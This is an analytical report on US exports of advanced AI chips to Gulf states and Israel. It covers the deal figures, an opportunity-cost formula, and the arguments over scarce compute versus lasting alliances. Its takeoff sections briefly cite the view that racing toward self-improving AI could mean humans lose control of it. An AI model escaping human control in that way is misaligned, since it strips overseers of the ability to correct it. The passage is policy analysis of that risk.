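# Exporting advanced AI chips to allied countries: what it costs if powerful AI comes soon

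## The chip deals and the question they raise

Since May 2025 the United States has agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and, most recently, Qatar buy large numbers of its most advanced AI chips. Washington had restricted such sales to the Gulf for about two years before that. The deals raise the question of what the United States gives up by exporting the chips. American developers might badly need that computing power if AI progress became very fast. If progress is slower, the exports may secure alliances whose benefits outlast the chips.

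The number of chips in these deals is harder to establish than it appears from the headlines. The figures come from governments, companies and unnamed officials, and they count different kinds of chip. Many describe what is planned or permitted rather than what has been shipped.

### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips in AI data centres. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. Developers use compute to build models, which is called training, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. In training, thousands of GPUs work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is used to answer a customer's question, write software or carry out research, for instance. If a company's models can do research, it gets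 more done by running more copies at once, so inference matters here as much as training. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The level that matters for chip exports is the ability to do most AI research, because AI could then speed up its own improvement. Takeoff speed is how quickly capability grows once AI does much of that research. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate, so someone could expect AI to reach that level only in 2045 and still expect a fast takeoff.

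The opportunity cost of selling a chip is the value of the best alternative use given up. When Nvidia sells a chip to a buyer in Riyadh at full price, neither the company nor the United States loses money, but the chip can't be used elsewhere, perhaps in a Texas data centre where an American developer is short of capacity. The opportunity cost is close to zero if Nvidia could have made another chip for Texas, but it could be very large if chips are scarce and a few months of extra compute would decide who leads in AI.

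### Partners without a defence treaty

The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel are not allies of the United States in the strict sense, because it has no mutual-defence treaty with them like those it has with NATO members, Japan and South Korea. Journalists and officials still often call the Gulf states allies. Freifeld (2026), for example, uses the word for the UAE in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

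The Gulf states are formally security partners of the United States. Washington designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records, and the two governments have a framework for military cooperation and arms sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the country "an important strategic partner" when the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a joint AI campus in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Because no treaty backs these partnerships, the terms of the chip deals have to settle more of what each side owes the other.

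### The end of the general rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. A year later it extended the rules to other countries, including the UAE, out of concern that China might get the chips through intermediaries, according to Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*. This is called diversion, and it happens when exported chips, or remote access to them, pass to a country or firm that is not allowed to have them.

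In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement to the whole world and put dozens of countries in a second tier, with limits on how many chips they could buy. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses chip exports, announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and soured relations with the second-tier countries.

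The repeal was incomplete. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and later a replacement, but fourteen months on, the worldwide licence requirement was still in the text of the regulations. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the most restricted group or in Macau. The practical effect was still large. With the general limits gone, each Gulf state had to negotiate separately how many chips it could buy.

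### The United Arab Emirates

The best-known figure on this subject also has the weakest evidence behind it. On 13 May 2025 Hawkins and colleagues, citing anonymous sources, reported that the US government was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. The reporters warned that the terms could still change. They also wrote that G42 alone would get around four times what it would have been allowed under the AI Diffusion Rule, which was about to be withdrawn.

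Two days later the governments announced their framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the campus's size in gigawatts and square miles but did not give a number of chips. G42 would build the site and operate it with several American companies, and the compute would be for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud-computing companies) and other approved cloud providers. The announcement of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that forms the first phase of the campus, followed within days. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and gives 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts.

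The licences came in smaller batches. Combs reports in *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* that Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had licences for the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE, and that it had obtained others in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 is an Nvidia chip from 2020. The September licences covered the GB300, a far more powerful model from Nvidia's Blackwell generation of 2025, so the number of physical processors was much smaller than 60,400. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, relying on Bloomberg, reports that the first Nvidia licences under the May framework, granted the same autumn, went only to American data centre operators and not to G42. The article treats the figure of 500,000 a year as agreed but cites no official text for it.

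On 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42's allowance is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the unnamed sources had described. The ceiling has mattered less since July 2026, because a new rule lets G42 and other listed recipients in the UAE import such chips without a licence and specifies no quantity.

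There is little evidence of actual deliveries. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way. He gave no number. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that in August an executive of Khazna Data Centers, which is building the site, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed, that installation was under way inside, and that the company would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. This account relies on the word of Khazna, which has an interest in reassuring its customers. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the capacity due in 2026 at 500 megawatts, but every other account,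 including those of OpenAI and Khazna, gives the safer figure of 200.

The later phases are even less certain. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country. G42 responded that work was going ahead as planned. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that by late October it was unclear how far even the first phase had got, and that the later phases were still only plans.

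### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel

Humain has announced plans for many more chips than it has permission to import. In May 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply it with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 Blackwell processors, for up to 500 megawatts of capacity. On the day of the US approval for 35,000 chips, Humain presented a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. It is not clear how many of the 600,000 would stay in the United States and therefore not be exports. Humain also announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Qazinform's *U.S. approves AI chip exports to Saudi and UAE tech firms*.

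The plan that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 is smaller and more concrete. According to The National, it covers 84 megawatts of new capacity in Saudi Arabia and about 27,000 GPUs, installed in two stages. In the first, starting in the last quarter of 2026, about 6,000 Blackwell chips drawing 14 megawatts would serve customers of Humain's own cloud service. In the second, starting in mid-2027, about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips would draw 70 megawatts. An American client, which the companies have not named, would use 50 megawatts of the second stage, about 60 percent of the total across both stages. The second stage still depends on final agreements.

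Humain's figures also show roughly how many chips a given amount of power can run. At 14 megawatts for 6,000 Blackwell chips, a gigawatt would run about 430,000 of them; at the Vera Rubin ratio, it would run 300,000. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would therefore hold between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips when full. The half a million chips a year reported by unnamed sources would total 1.5 million over three years. That is the right order of magnitude for the campus the two governments announced, which supports the reported figure somewhat but does not confirm it. The first 200 megawatts would hold about 86,000 Blackwell chips, more than twice what G42 received permission to buy in 2025. Filling them would require chips imported under some other authority, such as the licences of American operators or the rule of July 2026.

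Qatar's agreement is the largest for which an official document gives a number. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Commerce "has agreed to authorize" the exports, wording that leaves open how many licences it has issued so far.

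A week later Nvidia said that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in Israel by 2030. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) mentions no government approval for this plan. The article also compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE each received in 2025, which overstates the increase. The 2025 approvals covered only G42 and Humain, and Microsoft and other American operators held their own licences in the UAE. The like-for-like comparison is between the 100,000 chips allowed for QAI through 2028 and the 35,000 each for G42 and Humain, which are also state-backed.

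### Promises, licences and deliveries

The table separates three stages that news reports tend to merge. A promise or plan is what a government or company says it intends to do. An authorisation is permission from the Commerce Department to export up to some quantity. A delivery is chips that have arrived. "Not stated" means the source gives no figure for that stage.

| Date | Deal | Promised or planned | Authorised | Delivered | Origin of the figures |
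|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | End of the AI Diffusion Rule | No quantity; general limits fall away | No quantity | None | Official: Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2025 | UAE framework | Up to 500,000 chips a year to 2027, one-fifth for G42 | No total stated | Not stated | Unnamed sources: Hawkins and colleagues |
| May 2025 | UAE campus and Stargate UAE | 5 GW in all; first phase 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | Through the licences below and the rule of July 2026 | First batch of chips by May 2026, number not stated | Official and company: U.S. Department of Commerce, OpenAI; delivery from the Emirati ambassador: Khaleej Times |
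| May 2025 | Nvidia and Humain | Hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, 18,000 first | Not stated | Not stated | Company: The National |
| By September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Not stated | Equivalent of 21,500 plus 60,400 A100s | Not stated | Company: Combs |
| Autumn 2025 | American operators in the UAE | Part of the framework above | First Nvidia licences, number not stated | Not stated | Press, after Bloomberg: Tom's Hardware |
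| 19 November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Not stated | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | Not stated | Official: U.S. Department of Commerce |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain's purchase plan | 600,000 chips for Saudi and American sites | Only the 35,000 above | Not stated | Company: The National |
| October 2026 | Nvidia and Humain | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Not stated | First 14 MW due from late 2026 | Company: The National |
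| 23 November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce "has agreed to authorize" them | Not stated | Official: U.S. Department of Commerce |
| 30 November 2026 | Israel | Over 200,000 chips by 2030 | Not stated | Not stated | Company: The Wall Street Journal |

The rows can't be added together, because several overlap and they don't all count the same kind of chip. Many of the chips in the UAE framework would go to the campus, and Humain's 27,000 may be part of its 600,000. Hawkins and colleagues put G42's fifth of the framework at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A fifth of 500,000 chips a year for three years is only 300,000 chips, so each newer chip must count as three to five H100s. For Qatar, Commerce specifies only "advanced chips". By 2028 that could mean processors much more powerful than the GB300, so 100,000 chips for QAI may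 provide more than three times the compute of 35,000 for G42.

The table does show a wide gap between its columns. The largest promise would bring about 1.5 million chips to one country. The official approvals that give a number for the state-backed companies total 170,000 chips across three countries, if Qatar's agreement counts as an approval. For deliveries, the table has only a statement by an ambassador, which gives no figure. Estimates of what the United States has given up will therefore vary widely depending on which column they start from.

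### Counting the compute that American developers lose

Even a precise count of exported chips would overstate the loss to American developers. Some of the chips might never have reached them, and some will serve them abroad. The following formula separates these points:

**compute lost to American developers = exported compute × displacement rate × (1 − usable share)**

The formula is this report's own device for keeping the arguments in order. It does not come from the literature.

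Exported compute is the processing power sent abroad under the deals. It should be measured in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and should count the chips in working data centres, not the maximum a licence allows.

The displacement rate is the fraction of chips sent to the Gulf that American developers would otherwise have received and switched on. It is 1 if every chip sent there leaves an American data centre one chip short. It is 0 if Nvidia would have made fewer chips without the Gulf's orders, or if the chips would have sat in an American warehouse waiting for electricity, adding no compute.

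The usable share is the fraction of the exported capacity that American developers can still use for their own work. For example, an American company that runs training jobs in Abu Dhabi can still use that compute, even though it is abroad. The formula subtracts the usable share from 1 to count only the capacity that American developers can't use.

Qatar's agreement officially allots 100,000 chips to QAI and 200,000 to American operators. Suppose that QAI keeps all of its chips for itself and that American developers can use all of the others. The usable share is then two-thirds. With a displacement rate of 1, the loss is 300,000 × 1 × ⅓, or 100,000 chips. With a displacement rate of one-half, it is 50,000. If the American operators instead rent half of their chips to customers in the region, the usable share drops to one-third, and the loss at a displacement rate of one-half rises to 100,000.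 These inputs are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that a change in who uses the chips can cancel out a large change in displacement.

Ownership is a poor guide to the usable share, which may be larger or smaller than ownership suggests. G42, an Emirati company, is developing the Abu Dhabi campus primarily for OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware, so capacity that G42 builds and owns may end up being used by an American developer. But the U.S. Department of Commerce presented the campus as a platform from which American cloud companies would serve nearly half of the world's population. American companies would control the chips used to serve customers in Cairo or Mumbai and earn revenue from them, but a frontier developer could use those chips for its own research only by taking them away from those customers. The share can also change suddenly if a war or a decision by the host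 government puts a data centre out of reach.

The result is a quantity of compute, so estimating the opportunity cost also requires judging what a chip is worth at a given date. A hundred thousand chips missing in 2027 would matter a great deal if AI began to do most AI research that year and the takeoff lasted months. If AI doesn't reach that point until the 2040s, the chips in the table will be scrap long before then, and only the factories, power plants and political ties that the deals helped to pay for will remain.

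## The view that exports give up scarce compute

Some critics of the chip deals think the United States couldn't replace the chips it is selling in time. They argue that American developers would use every advanced chip they could get, and that chips will be most valuable in the months when AI begins to improve itself.

*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argued that exporting AI chips gives up scarce compute. It appeared in Foreign Policy on 8 May 2025, days before President Trump visited the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Phillips-Robins had advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on export controls from 2023 to 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*, so he was defending restrictions run by his former department.

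### Every chip has another buyer

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that because every major AI company was trying to buy all the chips it could find, a chip sold to a Gulf company was one that an American company went without. In the formula above, this means a displacement rate close to 1.

They expected the objection that the United States lacks the electricity to run more chips, and called it overblown. They thought much of the problem was regulatory, and that faster permits would let companies build at home. If that failed, developers could find plenty of energy in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway, which they considered far more reliable than the Gulf states. Exporting a chip gives up no compute only if the chip would otherwise have sat idle everywhere, and the option of building in those countries makes that less likely. A chip that can't run in Texas might still run for an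 American developer in Finland.

If a chip is worth more in Texas than in Riyadh, though, an American developer should be willing to outbid the Saudi buyer, and the government would have no need to step in. The scarcity argument therefore holds only if what a chip earns its buyer differs from what it is worth to the United States. There are reasons to expect that it does. A developer bids based on expected profit, and it can't charge anyone for the national advantage of staying ahead of China. A state-backed buyer can pay for prestige or security as well as profit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of G42, controls $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth funds.

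The two authors didn't oppose all sales. They thought limited exports, especially to data centres run by American companies, carried less risk, and they wanted Emirati companies to have only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

They have since changed their view of what the United States can do alone. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that physical, commercial and political constraints prevent the country from building the world's AI infrastructure by itself, and that it shouldn't rely solely on Gulf autocracies either. They now want a coalition of democracies to share the work, which concedes part of the energy argument they dismissed a year earlier. They still object to the Gulf deals, but the alternative to a data centre in Abu Dhabi may now be one in Canada.

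### Why a fast takeoff raises the price

The gap between a chip's market price and its value to the country would be widest if AI systems took over AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for American security policy, gives the example of a developer that builds one AI system able to do world-class research at 100 times human speed. With 10,000 copies, the developer would have the equivalent of a million researchers who never stop work. Every copy has to run on chips, so the size of this workforce depends on how much compute the developer has.

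Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate an even larger workforce in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If AI reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as it does today, they estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies currently employ. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

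Those automated researchers would need more chips to test their ideas. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to a finding by the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between compute for training models, running experiments and running AI workers. Customers want the same chips, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that safety researchers do too, but a chip can do only one of these jobs at a time.

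A better AI system can then start work on its successor immediately. Chan and colleagues contrast this with new hardware, which usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. This difference in speed is central to the argument about exports. If a takeoff lasts months, developers will go through it with the chips they already have and those they ordered earlier. Any chips they ordered after it began would arrive too late to replace those sold to the Gulf in 2026.

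A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. It covers the period between two milestones. At the first, an AI system can automate the engineering work of machine learning. At the second, AI surpasses human experts across all scientific fields. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, in line with an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports. Progress follows this rule:

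**pace of progress = research productivity × √(compute used for research)**

Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better AI systems get more research out of the same chips. Total compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold. If research keeps a constant share of the compute, it is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start (10 × √8).

Under the same rule, the extra progress from one additional chip is proportional to productivity divided by the square root of compute. This ratio rises by a factor of 10 ÷ √8, or about 3.5, by the end of the takeoff. The chip is a much smaller share of total compute than it would have been 18 months earlier, which lowers its value, but it runs far better AI researchers, which raises its value by more. If productivity had stayed flat while compute grew at the same rate, the chip would have added only about a third as much progress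 as at the start. The case for keeping chips at home until the decisive months therefore depends on productivity growth. Without it, chips lose value every year, and selling them early makes sense.

These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure anything that has happened. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same values, so its agreement isn't independent evidence for the figures.

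The winner of such a race could gain a large advantage over other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and they think the first country to achieve it might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to technology in general and predicts a century of progress in less than ten years.

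Hendrycks and colleagues think that if the United States raced ahead with all the compute it could gather, people would probably lose control of the AI, and that rivals would sabotage the effort if they could. Someone who agrees with them about takeoff could therefore doubt that more compute for American developers would make anyone safer. Supporters of the scarcity view can answer that the exported chips could also have run safety research, or let a leading developer slow down without losing its lead. But that answer holds only if developers would use the chips in these ways, and commercial pressure pushes them towards serving customers and improving capabilities instead.

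### Algorithms, talent and a few percent of compute

A slightly smaller stock of chips also might not change who leads. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) says a model's performance depends on data, algorithms and compute together, and argues that policymakers focus on compute partly because it suits export controls. Officials can count and license chips, but not ideas. On this view, one good algorithm or a few exceptional researchers might matter more than several percent of the country's compute.

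Defenders of the scarcity view reply that automated research makes these inputs harder to separate, because AI systems running on chips can do the work of talented researchers, and the experiments that produce better algorithms use chips too. Epoch AI, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), found that compute already accounts for most of AI companies' expenses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a government can influence where chips go within a year or two, while talent and data take much longer to build up.

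The reply shows why compute matters, but not that a few percent would be decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Four percent more compute would make it only about 2 percent faster, which would end an 18-month takeoff about a week sooner.

At the final pace, a week contains as much progress as about six months did at the start. American developers would still be ahead of China after losing a week if their lead were several months, but the exported chips could matter a good deal if it were only a few weeks. If every American developer lost the same fraction of its compute, their ranking relative to each other wouldn't change.

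The loss could also be larger than the square-root rule implies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests whether additional research labour can make up for a lack of compute, and gets opposite answers from two models. Labour can make up for it in the baseline model, but achieves little without proportionally more compute in a model where researchers must run experiments at the scale of the largest AI systems. In that case, 4 percent fewer chips might mean nearly 4 percent slower progress. But the conditions that make each chip most valuable would also make a very fast takeoff less likely, which is a problem for the scarcity view.

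### A race for capable AI

Both sides of the argument over the Gulf deals say they want America to win the AI race, but they mean different things by winning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticised the deals on this point in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, directing his criticism mainly at David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI. As Mowshowitz reads him, Sacks counts a company such as G42 as part of the American side if it runs on American chips, and so believes that every sale strengthens the United States.

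Mowshowitz sees the race as being about "who has compute and who gets superintelligence", meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In his view, Nvidia's market share matters to its shareholders, but a country that sells its chips to protect its lead in compute gives up that lead. He also doubts that chip sales tie customers to the rest of America's AI industry, since a customer can often switch AI models by changing a few lines of code, whichever chips it owns.

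Mowshowitz says his view assumes that the supply of advanced chips is roughly fixed and that the large American technology companies have the money to buy all of it. He accepts that Gulf money matters much more if either assumption is wrong. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that defended the deals, thought American companies might have trouble financing so much construction. Mowshowitz was unconvinced because those companies can borrow cheaply.

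Mowshowitz's disagreement with Sacks is narrower than it looks, because he would support a deal under certain conditions. The United States would have to keep control of the chips and the upper hand in the relationship, no better terms could be available, and the partnerships would have to be worth more diplomatically than he could see from public information. He would also need one of two things to be true: either American companies couldn't have paid for or powered most of the chips, or China had spare chips of its own that it couldn't deploy without the Gulf. If the first is true, the displacement rate is low, and exports do little harm to American developers even by Mowshowitz's definition of winning.

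Schneider wrote more bluntly that the deals would "cannibalize US build-out" and leave the world with three independent centres of AI hardware, when the United States could have had only China to contend with. He also thought Washington could have asked for far more, because without American chips the Gulf would have had none.

### The race to build offshore

Selling only to American companies wouldn't satisfy these critics. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that once one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, the others come under pressure to follow so they don't fall behind. These decisions could each make sense for the company involved and still move a large part of the industry abroad, even if every developer would have preferred that they all stay home.

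Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the same pressure in a July 2025 memo to staff. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had argued against big data centres in the Middle East because, without a central authority to block them, companies would compete to deepen their ties with the region. He believed most of his rivals were now willing to put their largest training runs, of 5 gigawatts, in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. He announced that Anthropic would also seek Gulf investment, although he still opposed large training clusters there.

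This is good evidence that a leading developer felt the pressure, at least over money, but weaker evidence about the other companies, since Amodei was describing his competitors' views. No one has yet been able to carry out such a plan at the Abu Dhabi campus, where the first 200 megawatts were still being fitted out in August 2026.

An unnamed American official told The New York Times that the G42 deal could mean the most powerful AI training facility in 2029 would be in the UAE rather than the United States, according to a passage that ChinaTalk reproduces. The campus's planned size makes this conceivable, since the chip analyst Lennart Heim judged it bigger than any other major AI infrastructure project announced at the time. But the Commerce Department said the site was meant to serve customers in the region. That work is mostly inference, which a company could run in Abu Dhabi while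 keeping its largest training runs at home. The official's scenario depends on the campus reaching full size and a developer choosing to train there.

Cheap power is a smaller attraction than Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy first suggested. *The Compute Coalition*, which they wrote with Tawil, models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million over its lifetime, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. The UAE comes out ahead by about 3.5 percent in lifetime value, mainly because major projects there take about 22 months to start operating, compared with 24 in the United States. The United States would move ahead if its typical project took nine months less. In the paper's scenario for a short war, with a six-month delay, higher building costs and war insurance, the UAE falls 1.7 percent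 behind.

On these numbers, developers have a modest incentive to build in the Gulf, but American permitting reform or a regional war could reverse it. According to the paper, however, 100 megawatts is no longer the scale of frontier training, so the result is weak evidence about the largest sites. A developer in a close race might also value two months much more than a financial model would imply.

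### Lost quantity, lost location and leakage

Critics often present several dangers together. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for instance, warned that hasty deals could send a growing industry abroad, weaken American control over frontier AI and let technology reach China. These dangers are easier to weigh as separate claims about how much compute American developers have, where it is, and whether China gets any.

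The claim about quantity, that American developers end up with fewer chips, holds only if chips are scarce, and it applies mainly to chips that Gulf companies keep. In the UAE, G42 would reportedly get a fifth of the 500,000 chips exported each year. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* gives the same split. If American developers could use every chip that American companies install there, they would lose at most 100,000 chips a year.

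The other 400,000 would belong to American companies but sit in Abu Dhabi. The claim about location is that the United States loses some control over them, even if chips are plentiful overall. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare this to the long American dependence on Middle Eastern oil. The comparison is limited because, as CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out, no single place controls the supply of compute, which depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, so an oil-style embargo would be much harder to impose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still think that a host with a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure could do real damage by credibly threatening to switch it off.

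Leakage to China would be harmful even if Nvidia could make enough chips for everyone. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy worry about it because China is the UAE's largest trading partner outside oil and Saudi Arabia's largest overall, and because Chinese users might reach American AI systems through Gulf data centres. The same chips would make more difference in China than in the United States. According to *The Compute Coalition*, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 14 percent. If those shares reflect computing power, an amount equal to 1 percent of American capacity would add more than 5 percent to China's. A small leak could therefore narrow the American lead more than a much larger loss of chips to the Gulf, though the likelihood of a leak depends on the safeguards at each site.

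## The view that exports build lasting alliances

Supporters of the Gulf deals care more about whose technology other countries build on than about who has the most chips this year. If AI spreads through the world economy over decades, as computers did, the chips sold in 2026 will be obsolete early on. The software, contracts and working relationships built around them could last much longer and give the supplier influence over its customers.

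David Sacks made this case for the White House, measuring success by global market share. In a Dailymotion video, he said the United States will have won if American chips and models have about 80 percent of the world market in five years, and lost if the leaders are Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. He said the United States had already lost this way in 5G mobile networks, and that countries denied American technology will turn to China. *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser* (Combs, 2026) reports that Sacks compared the Gulf deals to the partnerships that helped Microsoft and Intel dominate desktop computing in the 1990s.

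The Commerce Department approves chip exports and also runs a programme to promote AI exports. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* describes the aim as a world where data centres run on American chips and applications are built on American models.

Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, puts more weight on quantity. In a January 2026 memo for the institute, he described the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that the United States can win only by adding its partners' data centres to its own. He considered the 35,000 chips approved for each of G42 and Humain modest, but valued the approvals as a legal precedent that other countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could follow. Soliman counts a data centre in Abu Dhabi as a gain for America, but under the formula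 in the first section, it is a loss unless American developers can use it or the chips would have gone unused at home.

Market share and total capacity do not by themselves give a country influence. Microsoft and Intel made a great deal of money from their dominance, but it is hard to name a government that changed its foreign policy because it relied on Windows or Intel chips. The alliance argument therefore holds only if customers' dependence on American technology gives Washington influence, and its supporters point to four ways this could happen.

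### Software written for Nvidia chips

Programmers usually write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own hardware. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt that software, test it again and retrain its engineers. This takes more work with every application the company has built.

Microsoft has argued that the difficulty of switching suppliers will keep the UAE using American technology. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a senior Microsoft executive told visiting American policy scholars in late 2024 that a return to Huawei might soon be prohibitively difficult. The paper doubts this, because a large AI company has enough engineers to overcome such barriers. It notes that Anthropic already used several cloud providers and had begun using Amazon's own chips.

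G42 is trying to avoid being tied to one chip supplier. Its representatives told the visitors that they wanted to "abstract the silicon away", which means putting software between customers and chips so that customers needn't know which chips they are using. G42 was already the largest customer of the chip start-up Cerebras and had a partnership with Qualcomm. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) lists similar deals by Humain: a $10 billion partnership with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and a preliminary agreement with Qualcomm.

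These alternatives are all American, so switching to them reduces dependence on Nvidia more than dependence on Washington. AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same American approvals, as the business publication EnterpriseAM notes. But software that already runs on several kinds of chip is also easier to move to a Chinese one.

For now, almost all of the UAE's access depends on Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes the crisis at the company as a new source of uncertainty for the region's plans. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), the new chair said he expected Nvidia to meet its commitments to customers and keep its product schedule.

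### Cloud contracts

A customer that rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft keeps its data and applications on the provider's systems. Amazon and Humain are investing more than $5 billion in an "AI zone" that will include training programmes and AI agents for the Saudi government. Once ministries rely on those agents, they will have to move their data, rebuild their applications and retrain their staff if they change provider.

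Kody McKinley, a US Army veteran who worked in cyber operations, thinks such contracts can serve some of the purposes that military bases once did. His example in *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, which came with a seat on G42's board, deeper audits and the use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Whoever runs the cloud can control where data is stored, who administers the system and which models a customer can use. McKinley argues that these controls give Washington a veto when a partner crosses a security line.

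However, if Washington used its veto by ordering an American company to cut off a ministry's services, governments elsewhere would have a reason to avoid American clouds. McKinley himself calls the leverage fragile and warns that a major outage alone could break a partner's trust.

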